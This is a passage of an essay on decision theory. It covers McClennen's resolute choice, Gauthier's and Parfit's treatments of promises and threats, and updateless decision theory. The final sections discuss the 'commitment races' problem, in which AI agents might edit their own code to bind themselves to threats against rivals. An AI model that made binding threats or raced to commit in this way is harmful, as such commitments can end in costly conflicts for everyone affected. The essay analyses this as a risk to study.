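# Edward McClennen's resolute choice and the commitment races problem for AI agents

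## McClennen's case for keeping to a plan

Resolute choice means adopting the plan that looks best in advance and carrying it out, even if one would now choose otherwise when judging only what lies ahead. This ability lets an agent keep a promise after the other side has done its part, but it also lets the agent carry out a threat that harms both sides, so the question is when it helps agents cooperate and when it hurts. The question matters for AI agents because they may become able to bind themselves. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo coined the name "commitment races problem" for the worry that such agents will rush to commit before they understand one another.

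The term "resolute choice" comes from Edward McClennen, a philosopher of rational choice. He set out the theory in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen 1990). *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) states it more briefly and then applies it to social rules. The argument starts with a single person who has several choices to make in a row.

### Trees, plans and expected utility

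Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a tree. In the usual notation, a square marks a point where the person chooses, a circle marks a chance event, and every branch ends in an outcome (reviewed in Lotito, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*). A plan specifies what the person will do at each square she might reach.

To compare plans, she needs a way of ranking gambles, and the standard one is expected utility. She gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how much she wants it, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. In the notation of Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a gamble X is at least as good for her as a gamble Y exactly when Σ u(o)p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)p_Y(o), where the sums run over all outcomes o. So if she prefers X to Y, she must also prefer a 25% chance of X to a 25% chance of Y, provided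 that the other 75% is the same. Theorists call this requirement independence.

Many people break it. Suppose a person faces a decision tree with a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a square, where she chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. At the start, planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.8), and planning to take the sure sum gives her a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose she prefers the plan to gamble at the start, but would rather have the $3,000 at the square. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and Lotito works through McClennen's own example of it, which uses $2,400 and $2,500.

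Expected utility theory rules out this pattern. If the utility of nothing is zero, her preference at the square means that u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000), so she should have preferred the sure sum from the start as well.

### Three ways through one tree

A myopic chooser picks the plan that looks best now and does not ask whether she will keep to it. She sets out meaning to gamble, but takes the $3,000 when she reaches the square. McClennen's version of the tree has an extra branch that shows how this loses her money. At the start, she can have what the sure-sum plan would give her, plus one dollar whatever happens. She turns the offer down because she thinks she is going to gamble. But she does not gamble, so she ends up with a dollar less in every outcome than if she had accepted.

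A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and picks the best plan among those she will carry out. She knows that she would take the $3,000, so she rules out the plan to gamble and accepts the extra dollar if anyone offers it. She may still be able to get the gamble by paying someone $50 at the start to gamble on her behalf, under instructions she can't revoke. If she wants the gamble enough, she pays. A resolute chooser who wants the same gamble takes it herself when she reaches the square, so she doesn't need to pay the $50.

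| | Square never reached (75%) | Gamble would win (20%) | Gamble would lose (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Sophisticated, nobody to hire | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Sophisticated, pays $50 | −$50 | $3,950 | −$50 |
| Resolute | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |

The resolute chooser finishes $50 ahead of the one who paid in every column. She does not always finish ahead of the sophisticated chooser who had nobody to hire. In the last column, the gamble leaves her with nothing, while the sure sum would have been worth $3,000 to her.

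Binding oneself can have drawbacks besides the money it costs. Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast before he hears the Sirens, gives up his freedom for a time and, as McClennen remarks, risks a mutiny while he cannot move. McClennen is concerned with a person who still thinks clearly and has learned nothing new, not with a Ulysses overpowered by the song as he might be by an addictive drug. This person decides afresh at each step and finds that her ranking of the options has changed. Attitudes to risk are one cause of such a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes another, which is that people discount the future so that they can come to prefer a small reward, once it is close, to a larger and later one they had previously preferred.

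### Separability and the argument against it

A resolute chooser gives up separability, the condition that a later choice depends only on what can still happen, and not on earlier plans or on branches that did not occur. McClennen tests for separability by cutting the tree off at the square and giving the remainder to the same person as a new problem. Separability requires her to make the same choice in the original tree as she would in the new one. The person in the example would take the $3,000 in the new problem, so she violates separability if she gambles at the square.

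In the 1990 book, separability is one of several conditions on planning, each plausible on its own. Another is that a plan acceptable at the start should remain acceptable as one carries it out. A third is that it should make no difference whether one settles everything in a single move or step by step. A person whose ranking of the options reverses partway through cannot meet all of these conditions. The myopic chooser abandons her plan, the sophisticated chooser treats a plan in steps differently from the same plan in one move, and the resolute chooser drops separability. McClennen proposes choosing which condition to drop by comparing the results.

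McClennen first considers three defences of separability. The first is that only the preferences a person has at the moment of choice can move her to act. McClennen agrees, but replies that she may at that moment prefer to do what she had intended, and that the real issue is whether she has a reason to. The second defence appeals to intuition, but he notes that after forty years of debate many theorists have the opposite intuition. The remaining defence is practical and holds that people who violate separability end up worse off, but in the cases at hand the people who respect it pay $50 for nothing.

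McClennen's positive argument is that only her own disposition to decide afresh keeps the sophisticated chooser from the free gamble. Once she sees this, she has a reason to change that disposition. He points out that decision theorists already argue this way against myopia. They say that myopia leaves you worse off and that you could avoid the loss by choosing differently, so you should. He asks them to apply the same argument to sophisticated choice.

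The economist Mark Machina rejects separability on other grounds. He holds that a risk a person has run can still be relevant after it fails to come about, because she has consumed it. One of his examples is a mother with a single treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give it to her, though she was indifferent between the children before the toss. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets it", and nothing outside the remaining tree has to count. This seems right about the mother, but it is less clear what would play the role of fairness for someone who only wants money.

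### The limit McClennen sets

McClennen's 1993 article defends only plans that are good both for the self who makes them and for the later self who must carry them out, a standard he calls intrapersonal optimality. He does not defend being resolute by tyrannising one's later selves. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, finds the same limit in McClennen's 1990 book and illustrates it with a dieter named Irene. Today Irene rates sticking to her diet at 5, having her dentist wire her jaw shut at 4 and giving up the diet at 1. When the time comes, she will rate them at 3, 1 and 5. She knows that, left to temptation, she would give up, so she is ready to call the dentist. But sticking to the diet is better than the wired jaw for Irene both now (5 against 4) and later (3 against 1), and that gives the later Irene a reason to keep the resolve.

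McClennen's argument depends heavily on the dentist being available. Without one, a sophisticated Irene would give up the diet, and the later Irene would get her 5. The same is true of the tree with the $3,000. If the alternative to resolve is to pay $50, then even at the square the person is better off holding the gamble without the fee than with it. If there is nobody to hire, the alternative is $3,000 in hand, which the self at the square prefers, so the plan to gamble fails McClennen's test. His argument is therefore strongest for people who would otherwise actually pay to bind themselves.

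Resolute choice also has more familiar limits. A resolute chooser is no longer bound by her plan once she learns something new about the outcomes. A person who doubts her own capacity to choose rationally has less reason to be resolute. McClennen claims only that being resolute is rational in certain kinds of sequential problem.

### What happens at the moment of choice

Gustafsson's book defends expected utility with money pumps, schemes in which a person whose preferences violate the theory ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. A resolute person can escape such a scheme by planning to refuse every trade and then refusing, so Gustafsson has reason to refute resolute choice. He asks what is supposed to be going on in her mind when the tempting offer arrives, and rejects all six accounts he finds in the literature.

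On the simplest account, she still prefers the $3,000 and gambles anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences, properly described, already cover everything she cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier, whose theory is close to McClennen's, had replied that following the plan is better for her than never having adopted it. Gustafsson objects that when she reaches the square, she can choose the $3,000 but cannot choose never to have adopted the plan.

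Adopting the plan may have changed her preferences, so that she now wants the gamble. But then she has escaped by giving up the preferences under attack, which concedes the point. Or the plan may have made her unable to deviate, though Gustafsson doubts that plans ever do this. He adds that if a person can reprogram or disable herself at the start, the tree should include that as a further option, which may have drawbacks.

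She might instead care about steadfastness for its own sake. Gustafsson sees no reason why the mere fact of an earlier decision should matter to her now, whether this concern is treated as a preference about preferences or as part of the outcomes. On the last account, a modest one, she keeps to her plan unless she prefers not to. This doesn't help her at the square, where she does prefer not to.

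It seems that a defender of McClennen should stand by the first account. Gustafsson dismisses the comparison with never having planned because that option is no longer available. This assumes that only what is still available can count, which again presupposes separability. The resolute person follows her plan because being able to follow such plans spares her the losses of binding herself, not out of attachment to the plan. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports the point differently, by asking whether a person's attitude to a gamble as a whole is one of her ends in its own right. If it is, the trouble she runs into over a series of choices does not prove her irrational. Even so, Gustafsson's question has some force for a person who faces a single such choice and has already received whatever her resolve could bring her.

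### Does doing better prove anything?

Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, objects to the form of McClennen's argument. McClennen infers that a way of choosing is rational from the fact that people who choose that way do better. Drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, Verbeek compares this with belief. A careful inquirer can reach a false belief and a careless one can reach a true belief, so truth does not show that a belief was rational. Likewise, success would be neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a way of choosing is rational.

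Gauthier denies the parallel between belief and action. Someone living under Stalin may recognise that her life would go better if she believed whatever the party claimed, against the evidence, but nobody can recognise, at the moment of acting, that an action will succeed and also that it goes against procedures aimed at success. Verbeek answers that success in action should be compared with truth in belief, rather than with a better life, and that nobody can knowingly reach a truth by ignoring the procedures aimed at truth either.

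Verbeek also doubts that "better" always has a clear meaning. He describes a person who does not know the odds and picks the lottery that minimises her worst regret, meaning the most she could turn out to have missed. Depending on which of three events occurs, lottery A pays $5, $2 or $10, lottery B pays $10, $5 or $1, and lottery C pays nothing, $10 or $4. When all three are on offer, the worst regrets are $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C, so she picks A. Without B, the worst regrets are $8 for A and $6 for C, so she picks C. In pairs she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no best outcome that she could secure by being resolute. The objection does not apply to the person with the $3,000, whose ranking of lotteries need not be circular.

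The best answer to Verbeek's main charge is McClennen's parallel with myopia. If doing better is no evidence of rationality, the usual argument against the myopic chooser fails along with the argument for the resolute one. Verbeek accepts this and holds that each of the three ways of choosing can be rational in some circumstances. Most decision theorists do not accept it, so McClennen's argument still works against them. Verbeek also grants that a way of choosing cannot be rational for someone who justifiably believes that it will fail, so results still matter a good deal to rationality even on Verbeek's view.

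### When resolve makes a difference

Every case so far depends on a preference that changes between the start of the tree and the later choice. For an expected-utility maximiser with stable preferences, multiplying both options by 0.25 doesn't change which one she prefers, so the plan that is best at the start is still best at the square. Verbeek cites a proof in McClennen's 1990 book that for such a person all the conditions on planning, including separability, hold at once. Sophisticated and resolute choice then lead her to the same actions.

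Sophisticated and resolute choosers again act differently if someone or something responds to the plan itself. The standard example is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day and do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and the rules forbid hypnotists and side bets. The puzzle arises even if your preferences never change. You would gladly be ill for a day for $1 million, and you would rather not be ill for nothing. A sophisticated chooser foresees that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, so she cannot form the intention and gets no money. A resolute chooser forms the intention, collects the million and drinks. She also passes McClennen's test, since even with the glass in her hand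 she is far better off than if she had been unable to form the intention.

As Verbeek notes, in this case her way of choosing itself benefits her, apart from the merits of the plans it recommends. Though billionaires who can read intentions are rare, ordinary people guess at one another's plans whenever they decide whether to trust a promise or give in to a threat.

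## Promises, threats and fair shares between people who keep to their plans

Resolute choice is easiest to extend to two people when one of them moves last. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells David Hume's story about two farmers who could help each other with the harvest. Gauthier tells it in the first person, but here his narrator is called Anna and the neighbour Carl. Anna's crops will be ready next week and Carl's in a fortnight, so Carl has to help first. By the time his crops are ripe, Anna has already had his help. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, and she is indifferent to Carl, so neither reputation nor affection gives her a reason to help him. The numbers below come from a later version of the story and measure how well each person's life goes.

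| | Carl | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps | 9 | 5 |
| Carl helps and Anna helps in return | 10 | 8 |
| Carl helps and Anna does not | 0 | 10 |

If both farmers are sophisticated, Carl foresees that Anna won't return his help, because she would get 10 by not returning it and only 8 by returning it. That would leave him with 0, so he stays at home, and he gets 9 while Anna gets 5. A resolute Anna plans to return the help and then does. If Carl believes she will, he helps her, because he expects 10 instead of 9, and Anna gets 8.

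But Carl has to be very sure that Anna will return his help. If p is the probability that she will, helping is worth 10p to him, which exceeds 9 only if p is above 90%.

### Whose problem is it?

McClennen analyses a similar game in his 1993 article. One player moves first and last, and the other moves in between. If the first player opts out at the start, each gets 3, and if both cooperate, each gets 4. But the first player can use the last move to take 5 and leave the other with 1. On one reading, opting out means paying a third party to make the last move as agreed. The second player would cooperate if sure that the first would do so at the end, so McClennen says that the first player's "quarrel is with herself". She is like the single chooser who pays the $50, and McClennen again concludes that she does better without separability. Anna's plan to return Carl's help also stays within McClennen's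 limit, since even while she is working in Carl's field she is better off with 8 than with 5.

McClennen assumes here that both players are fully rational and that each knows the other is. He makes the same assumption when he argues for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. He concedes that in ordinary life people often can't tell whom they are dealing with. He expects them to start with the usual methods of enforcement, build up a history of cooperation, and then drop those burdensome methods.

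Gauthier had reached a similar conclusion in a different way in a 1986 book. He argued that people benefit from being disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, because those others would exclude anyone they knew to be seeking the best deal at every step. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, observes that a person with this disposition benefits from the opportunities it brings, not from the choices she then makes. When the time comes to cooperate, she acts against her own preferences.

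McClennen's resolute chooser never does that. Anna prefers to help Carl, given that he has helped her and that she planned to reciprocate, although she would prefer the 10 if she considered the two outcomes apart from what led to them. McClennen thinks such context-dependent preferences can be useful, and are rational for that reason. He also insists that he is appealing to each person's own interests, not to the good of the pair. His account of Anna's preferences is open to Gustafsson's objection that she has then given up the preferences that made the case difficult.

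### Gauthier's test

By 1994, Gauthier had a more exact account of when a person should keep to a commitment. Anna is a poor deceiver and Carl is a good judge of sincerity, so she can win his help only by sincerely assuring him that she will do something costly for him if he helps her first. She cannot sincerely assure him of this while intending not to do it. She may change her mind later, but she cannot choose "assure him and then cheat" as a whole course of action. The best course she can choose is to give the assurance and honour it.

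Gauthier's test applies later, when Anna has to decide whether to go to Carl's field. She should carry out her commitment if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Returning the help leaves her with 8, and she would have had 5 without the commitment, so she should help Carl.

Once Carl has brought in her harvest, however, Anna has nothing more to gain from her commitment. MacIntosh argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that someone who chooses her intentions by what they gain her would then form a new intention to stay at home. Carl can foresee this, so he does not help her in the first place. MacIntosh's remedy is for Anna to change her aims so that she cares more about keeping her word than about her original goals. His objection seems to depend on letting her reassess the commitment by its future benefits alone, which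 is separability applied to intentions instead of actions. Someone who finds separability compelling will side with MacIntosh, but MacIntosh has not given McClennen a new reason to accept it.

### The lane

A threat is a sincere undertaking to do something harmful to both sides if the other person does not comply. If Anna tells Carl that she won't help him unless he helps her, she is not threatening him, because staying at home does her no harm.

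Gauthier's example of a real threat concerns the lane that joins the two farms to the public road. Carl's farm lies beyond Anna's, so he maintains the far stretch, which only he uses, and they have always shared the work on the rest. Now Carl proposes to stop helping with the shared part, reasoning that Anna will have to maintain it anyway. Anna threatens to let it go to ruin if he stops. She would most like to share the work, but would rather do it alone than have no lane. Carl would most like Anna to do all the shared work, but would rather do his part than have no lane. So if he believes the threat, he will keep helping.

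Suppose Carl stops despite Anna's threat. If Anna carries it out, nobody maintains the lane. If she had never made the threat, Carl would still have stopped, but she would be maintaining the lane alone, which she prefers to having nobody maintain it. Carrying out the threat therefore fails Gauthier's test. Since Anna can see this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat, and Carl has no reason to fear it.

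The same reasoning covers nearly all threats. When the time comes to honour an assurance, it has already worked, because the other person has done his part. But a threat has to be carried out only if it has failed, so anyone in that position already knows that making it was a mistake, and by definition she would have been better off giving way. Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence in 1984, and he admits that this result is somewhat embarrassing for him.

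### Risky promises and policies

The test also rules out some promises that both sides would welcome. In the later version of the harvest story, Anna does not know what mutual help will be worth to her. It has an 80% chance of leaving her with 8, as before, and a 20% chance of leaving her with 0. Carl gets 10 either way. An unconditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to Anna, more than the 5 she gets alone.

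But if her luck is bad, honouring the assurance gives her 0, and she would have had 5 if she had never given it. Under the test, she should then break her word. So the only assurance she can sincerely give is that she will help Carl if her luck is good. This is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to Carl, who can have 9 by staying at home. He does not help, and both lose a bargain they wanted. MacIntosh points out that such a risky promise has the structure of a threat, because carrying it out may leave the person who made it worse off than if she had kept quiet.

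Gauthier had earlier held that people should carry out any commitment that was rational when they made it. He now rejects this view, which would justify keeping the risky promise but also carrying out every threat that was worth making in advance. When a threat fails, Anna learns that making it was not to her advantage, and carrying it out would mean ignoring that. When Carl helps her in the ordinary harvest story, she learns nothing of the kind, because her assurance worked as she intended.

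He can justify some of the excluded threats and promises by treating them as parts of policies. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it brings in, but he now asks whether the firm is better off than if it had never had the policy. Anna's risky promise can be justified in the same way. Suppose that she faces ten such harvests, always gives an unconditional assurance, and has good luck in eight of them. She ends with 64, compared with 50 from harvesting alone, so she has reason to keep her word in the two bad years as well.

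A policy can justify threats as well as promises, but not what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would oblige the person to bring utter disaster on herself if they failed. Even if failure is so unlikely that such a threat looks worth making, carrying it out would lose her more than she has gained or could still gain from her policy, and she would have done better with no policy of threats at all. She would not carry it out, so she cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier accepts that this may leave her unable to make the one threat that would have saved her. He also suspects that policies of threatening benefit the threatener only against people who are less than fully rational, since it may be rational to respond with a policy of resisting threats.

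### The islander and the coconut

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines people who can adopt such policies. They are all transparent, meaning that they can't deceive one another, and they never do what they believe will be worse for them. One of them then becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out her threats. She can demand the largest share of any joint project by threatening not to take part, and the others will give in because refusing would be worse for them. She can also enslave them by threatening to destroy everyone, herself included.

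The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when doing so will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who can see that he is one will not threaten him, because she would then have to carry out the threat even though that would be worse for her. Parfit thinks that in such a world it would probably be best for each person to keep promises and ignore threats.

He then tests this with the case of two people alone on an island. One has a bomb and makes the other her slave by regularly threatening to blow up the island. The slave's life is still just worth living. The slave turns himself into a threat-ignorer, and she sees that he has changed, so he is free. One day she forgets that he has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut he has just picked. He refuses, and she sets off the bomb, which kills them both.

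Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but not to refuse, because he knew that refusing would be disastrous for him and better for no one. He thinks a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational, and he applies this to promises too. There may be good reasons to keep a promise when doing so is bad for you, but the advantage of being trustworthy is not one of them.

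Gauthier's 1994 test gives the same verdict as Parfit on the coconut, because the man is worse off dead than he would have been as a slave. Parfit therefore changes the story in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). In the new version, the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has on balance made his life go better, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse the coconut and die. A rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so giving way would soon set him free. Parfit grants that it makes some sense to stay true to a commitment to keep a promise if one has gained from that commitment, but he sees little sense in dying for a habit of ignoring threats because it was once useful.

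If Gauthier replies that a disposition has to be useful at the time of acting, his reply works for the man on the island but not for Anna. Her trustworthiness was useful while she needed Carl's help, but once he has helped her, she would do better without being trustworthy.

Gauthier and McClennen can answer the version with the rescue party. Both allow a person to abandon a plan when events differ from what she had reasonably expected, and an unexpected rescue would surely qualify. The general dilemma is harder to escape. Anyone who defends Anna's return of the favour has to accept that past benefits give her some reason to act, and then explain why they give a reason to keep promises but not every resolve that was once beneficial.

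### Does a failed threat meet McClennen's limit?

McClennen applies resolute choice to threats as well as promises. In the 1993 article, he writes that it provides a basis for "a policy of executing threats", because threats work more often when people know that the person making them will carry them out even after they have failed. He notes that he took a different view in a 1977 reply to the economist James Buchanan. He also approves of cultivating hostility towards people who exploit cooperators, even if no single act of retaliation is worthwhile.

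This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that a plan also be good for the later self. McClennen does not connect the two points, so what follows is an inference from that requirement. Once Carl has refused to work on the lane, the later Anna must either do the work alone or have no lane. Without her resolve, she would have done the work alone. Her resolve leaves her without a lane and worse off, so a single failed threat seems to fall outside the plans McClennen defends. A policy of threats can still qualify if the later self has gained enough from earlier threats that worked, which is close to the view Gauthier eventually reached.

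The answer also depends on what Anna would have done without resolve. Suppose she would have paid a lawyer to make the threat irrevocable. If Carl still refused, she would have had a ruined lane and a legal bill. Resolve leaves even the later Anna better off than that, because she saves the fee, so the threat meets McClennen's limit. The limit therefore offers little protection against threats where people have cheap and reliable ways of binding themselves.

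### Dividing the gains

Even people who make no threats have to decide how to share what they gain by cooperating. In *Resolute Choice in interaction*, Lotito studies three-move games in which, as in McClennen's example, one player moves first and last and the other moves in between. A resolute pair aims for an outcome that both prefer to the one they would reach by sophisticated choice. Some of these games have two such outcomes, and each player prefers a different one. Being resolute does not settle which one they should pick, and Lotito suggests they would have to bargain.

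In the usual theory of bargaining, which goes back to John Nash and John Harsanyi, each side's share depends on how it would fare without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. A side can therefore expect more if it would fare well without an agreement, or if it could make the other fare very badly. McClennen (1998), in *Rethinking rational cooperation*, objects that people who bargain on the basis of what they can threaten tend to end up in conflicts that hurt both sides.

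McClennen later developed this objection into a theory he called Full Cooperation. He argued that Nash and Harsanyi had added a theory of cooperation to a model of people who do not cooperate, and he doubted that people who bargain this way would achieve all the gains available to them. He was mainly concerned with a society's basic political contract. He proposed that people consider only strictly Pareto-optimal outcomes, those in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. Among those that leave everyone better off than having no contract, they should choose the most egalitarian.

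Suppose two people can agree on payoffs of (5, 5), (6, 8) or (4, 13), and each gets nothing without an agreement. Full cooperators reject (5, 5), although it is equal, because both would do better with (6, 8). They choose (6, 8) because it is more equal than (4, 13). McClennen regarded this as essentially John Rawls's principle of justice as fairness. Rawls had people choose principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what place they would have in it, and McClennen wanted to reach the same result without that device. His approach requires comparing one person's gains with another's, which the Nash solution does not.

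The theory is meant for people who are already willing to cooperate fully. The person who would get 13 from the last division has to give up 5 so that the other can have 2 more, and must not hold out for the 13 by threatening to walk away. One could fairly say that such people have accepted a moral limit on how they bargain and are not simply being rational in the economist's sense. McClennen would reply that they are rational, because they avoid the waste that threats bring. But this holds only if the others also refrain from threats, and a full cooperator who meets one of Parfit's threat-fulfillers still has to decide whether to give in.

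## Updateless agents and the argument that they will race to commit

People can rarely bind themselves completely or be certain of each other's intentions. AI agents may come closer to both, since a program can change its own code and another program may be able to inspect that code. *Timeline of decision theory* records that discussion of how such agents should choose grew on the online forum LessWrong from 2009 onward. One result was a theory that resembles resolute choice but goes further.

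### Paying Omega

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents the puzzle behind the theory. A being called Omega never lies and can predict what people will do. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, so you have nothing to gain by paying now.

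Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of $0. If you had known about the game then, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing Omega. But you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign one.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an AI that would pay. The AI knows its own code, S, and receives an input X containing all its memories and observations. It treats the world as a larger program in which S runs, perhaps in several places, including inside Omega's prediction. For each possible output Y, it considers how this larger program might run if S answered X with Y. It then gives the output with the highest value of Σ P_Y(E)U(E), where E is a possible history of the world, P_Y(E) is its probability if the output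 is Y, and U(E) is its utility.

Most decision theorists would have the AI first update its probabilities on X, and so stop counting the heads branch once it sees tails. Wei Dai's AI skips this step. If it starts with $100 and pays when Omega asks, it ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way, so paying is better by the same $4,950 on average.

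Wei Dai's approach became known as updateless decision theory. Despite the name, an updateless agent still uses what it observes. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI must give the probability that the next ball from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls remaining, so after two red draws the AI answers 3/8, as an ordinary learner would. It uses its observations to look up the answer in its policy, but not to revise the policy.

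In 2010, Wei Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose someone shows an AI the result of a coin toss and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless the AI would have made the same choice after the opposite result. An AI that chooses each output separately might take the $10 because it expects that it would have taken the $10 after the opposite result, while an AI that chooses a whole policy takes the $20 after either result.

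The best policy still depends on the probabilities the agent starts with. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%, and an agent that fixes its policy early has to rely on its estimate of p at that time.

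### How updateless choice differs from resolute choice

A resolute chooser keeps to a plan she has adopted. An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen earlier, even if it never made a plan. The difference doesn't matter in Kavka's toxin puzzle, because the resolute chooser forms her intention at midnight and drinks the next day. But in counterfactual mugging, a resolute chooser who has never heard of Omega has no plan to keep, so she can refuse to hand over the $100 without being irresolute, while the updateless agent pays.

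The two can differ even if she did make a plan. McClennen defends only plans that are also good for the later self, and on tails the later self is $100 poorer than if she had never planned to pay. Her plan would meet his standard if she would otherwise have paid someone to draw up a contract, because resolve would then save her the fee on heads or tails. An updateless agent does not require the plan to be good for its later self, and after tails it still counts the $10,000 that it now knows it will never receive.

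Updateless agents can also carry out threats that McClennen's limit and Gauthier's test would rule out. Anna threatened to let the lane go to ruin if Carl stopped working on it, and under Gauthier's test she should give way once he has stopped. An updateless Anna lets the lane go to ruin if the threat seemed likely enough to work given her earlier beliefs.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that theories of this kind belong to a separate subject, "commitment theory", and don't compete with the standard theories of choice. On this reading, an agent that follows them is cooperating with its past self. The description fits the updateless agent well, since that agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

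### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, starts with agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. He calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever they expect resisting to turn out worse, even if someone set up the situation to exploit them. He also calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Concern for reputation often restrains them. For example, a consequentialist child won't hand over her lunch money if that would invite much more bullying. But if the stakes are high enough, she may give in despite the effect on her reputation.

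In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In this example the drivers are Anna and Carl, and the payoffs are chosen for illustration.

| | Carl swerves | Carl drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Anna swerves | Anna 0, Carl 0 | Anna −1, Carl 1 |
| Anna drives straight | Anna 1, Carl −1 | Anna −10, Carl −10 |

If Anna throws her steering wheel out of the window and Carl sees her do it, he has to choose between −1 and −10, so he swerves. If both throw out their steering wheels before either looks, both get −10.

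Anna can take this risk after a careful calculation. Let q be the probability that Carl has already thrown out his wheel, and suppose that both will swerve if neither throws out a wheel. Throwing out her wheel is worth (1 − q) − 10q to Anna, and keeping it is worth −q, so she throws it out if q is below 10%. Carl may reason the same way about her, in which case they crash.

Carl swerves because he respects separability. He considers only what can still happen, not how Anna came to have no steering wheel. A resolute Carl who had planned to ignore such tricks would drive straight on. But resoluteness can also make Anna's bullying credible. If Carl knows that she keeps to her plans, she only has to plan to drive straight and doesn't need to remove her steering wheel. Parfit's threat-ignorer and threat-fulfiller would both find it useful to be able to keep to a plan.

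Anna without her wheel resembles McClennen's sophisticated chooser, who paid $50 to have someone else carry out her plan. An AI might get the same result almost for free by editing its code. Kokotajlo's consequentialists therefore don't have to be resolute to race, as long as they have a cheap way to bind themselves.

### First in logical time

Kokotajlo means committing first in what other researchers call logical time, the order in which agents work out facts about each other's reasoning. This can differ from the order of events by the clock. A chess player may imagine moving her bishop, see that she would lose, and move something else. Her actual move depends on the imagined game, so it comes later in logical time, although nobody played that game. Suppose an AI works out that a rival, which nobody has yet switched on, will insist on a large share of whatever they have to divide. If the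 AI settles for less because of this, the rival has won the race before anyone switches it on.

Merely thinking can therefore weaken an agent's position. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto describes a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin flip with whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that doesn't know the digit does best with a policy of paying. If it works out the digit and lets its choice depend on the answer, it loses the benefit of that policy. Similarly, an agent that thinks hard about a rival may discover that the rival won't back down. If the agent is a coward, it then gives in and ends up with less than if it had known nothing.

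Becoming updateless protects an agent only from what it has yet to learn. If it already believes that a rival has committed, giving in may look like its best policy. Kokotajlo concludes that consequentialists have a strong incentive to make themselves updateless as soon as possible. He compares this to making a whole set of commitments at once, since the agent's beliefs at that moment will govern how it responds to everything later. No real agent can work out all that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless. Thinking longer will lead it to better commitments, but it may also learn of a rival's commitment before making its own.

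Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is especially strong in acausal bargaining, where agents that cannot communicate adjust to one another by predicting what the others will do. An agent can't bluff in this setting because its rivals respond to its reasoning itself. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner. Soto quotes the researcher Abram Demski, who describes two updateless agents as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

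As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it. He thinks the stakes are high enough to justify far more thought about preventing AI agents from making disastrous commitments, though he does not claim that they will make them by default.

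### Two ideas of a fair share

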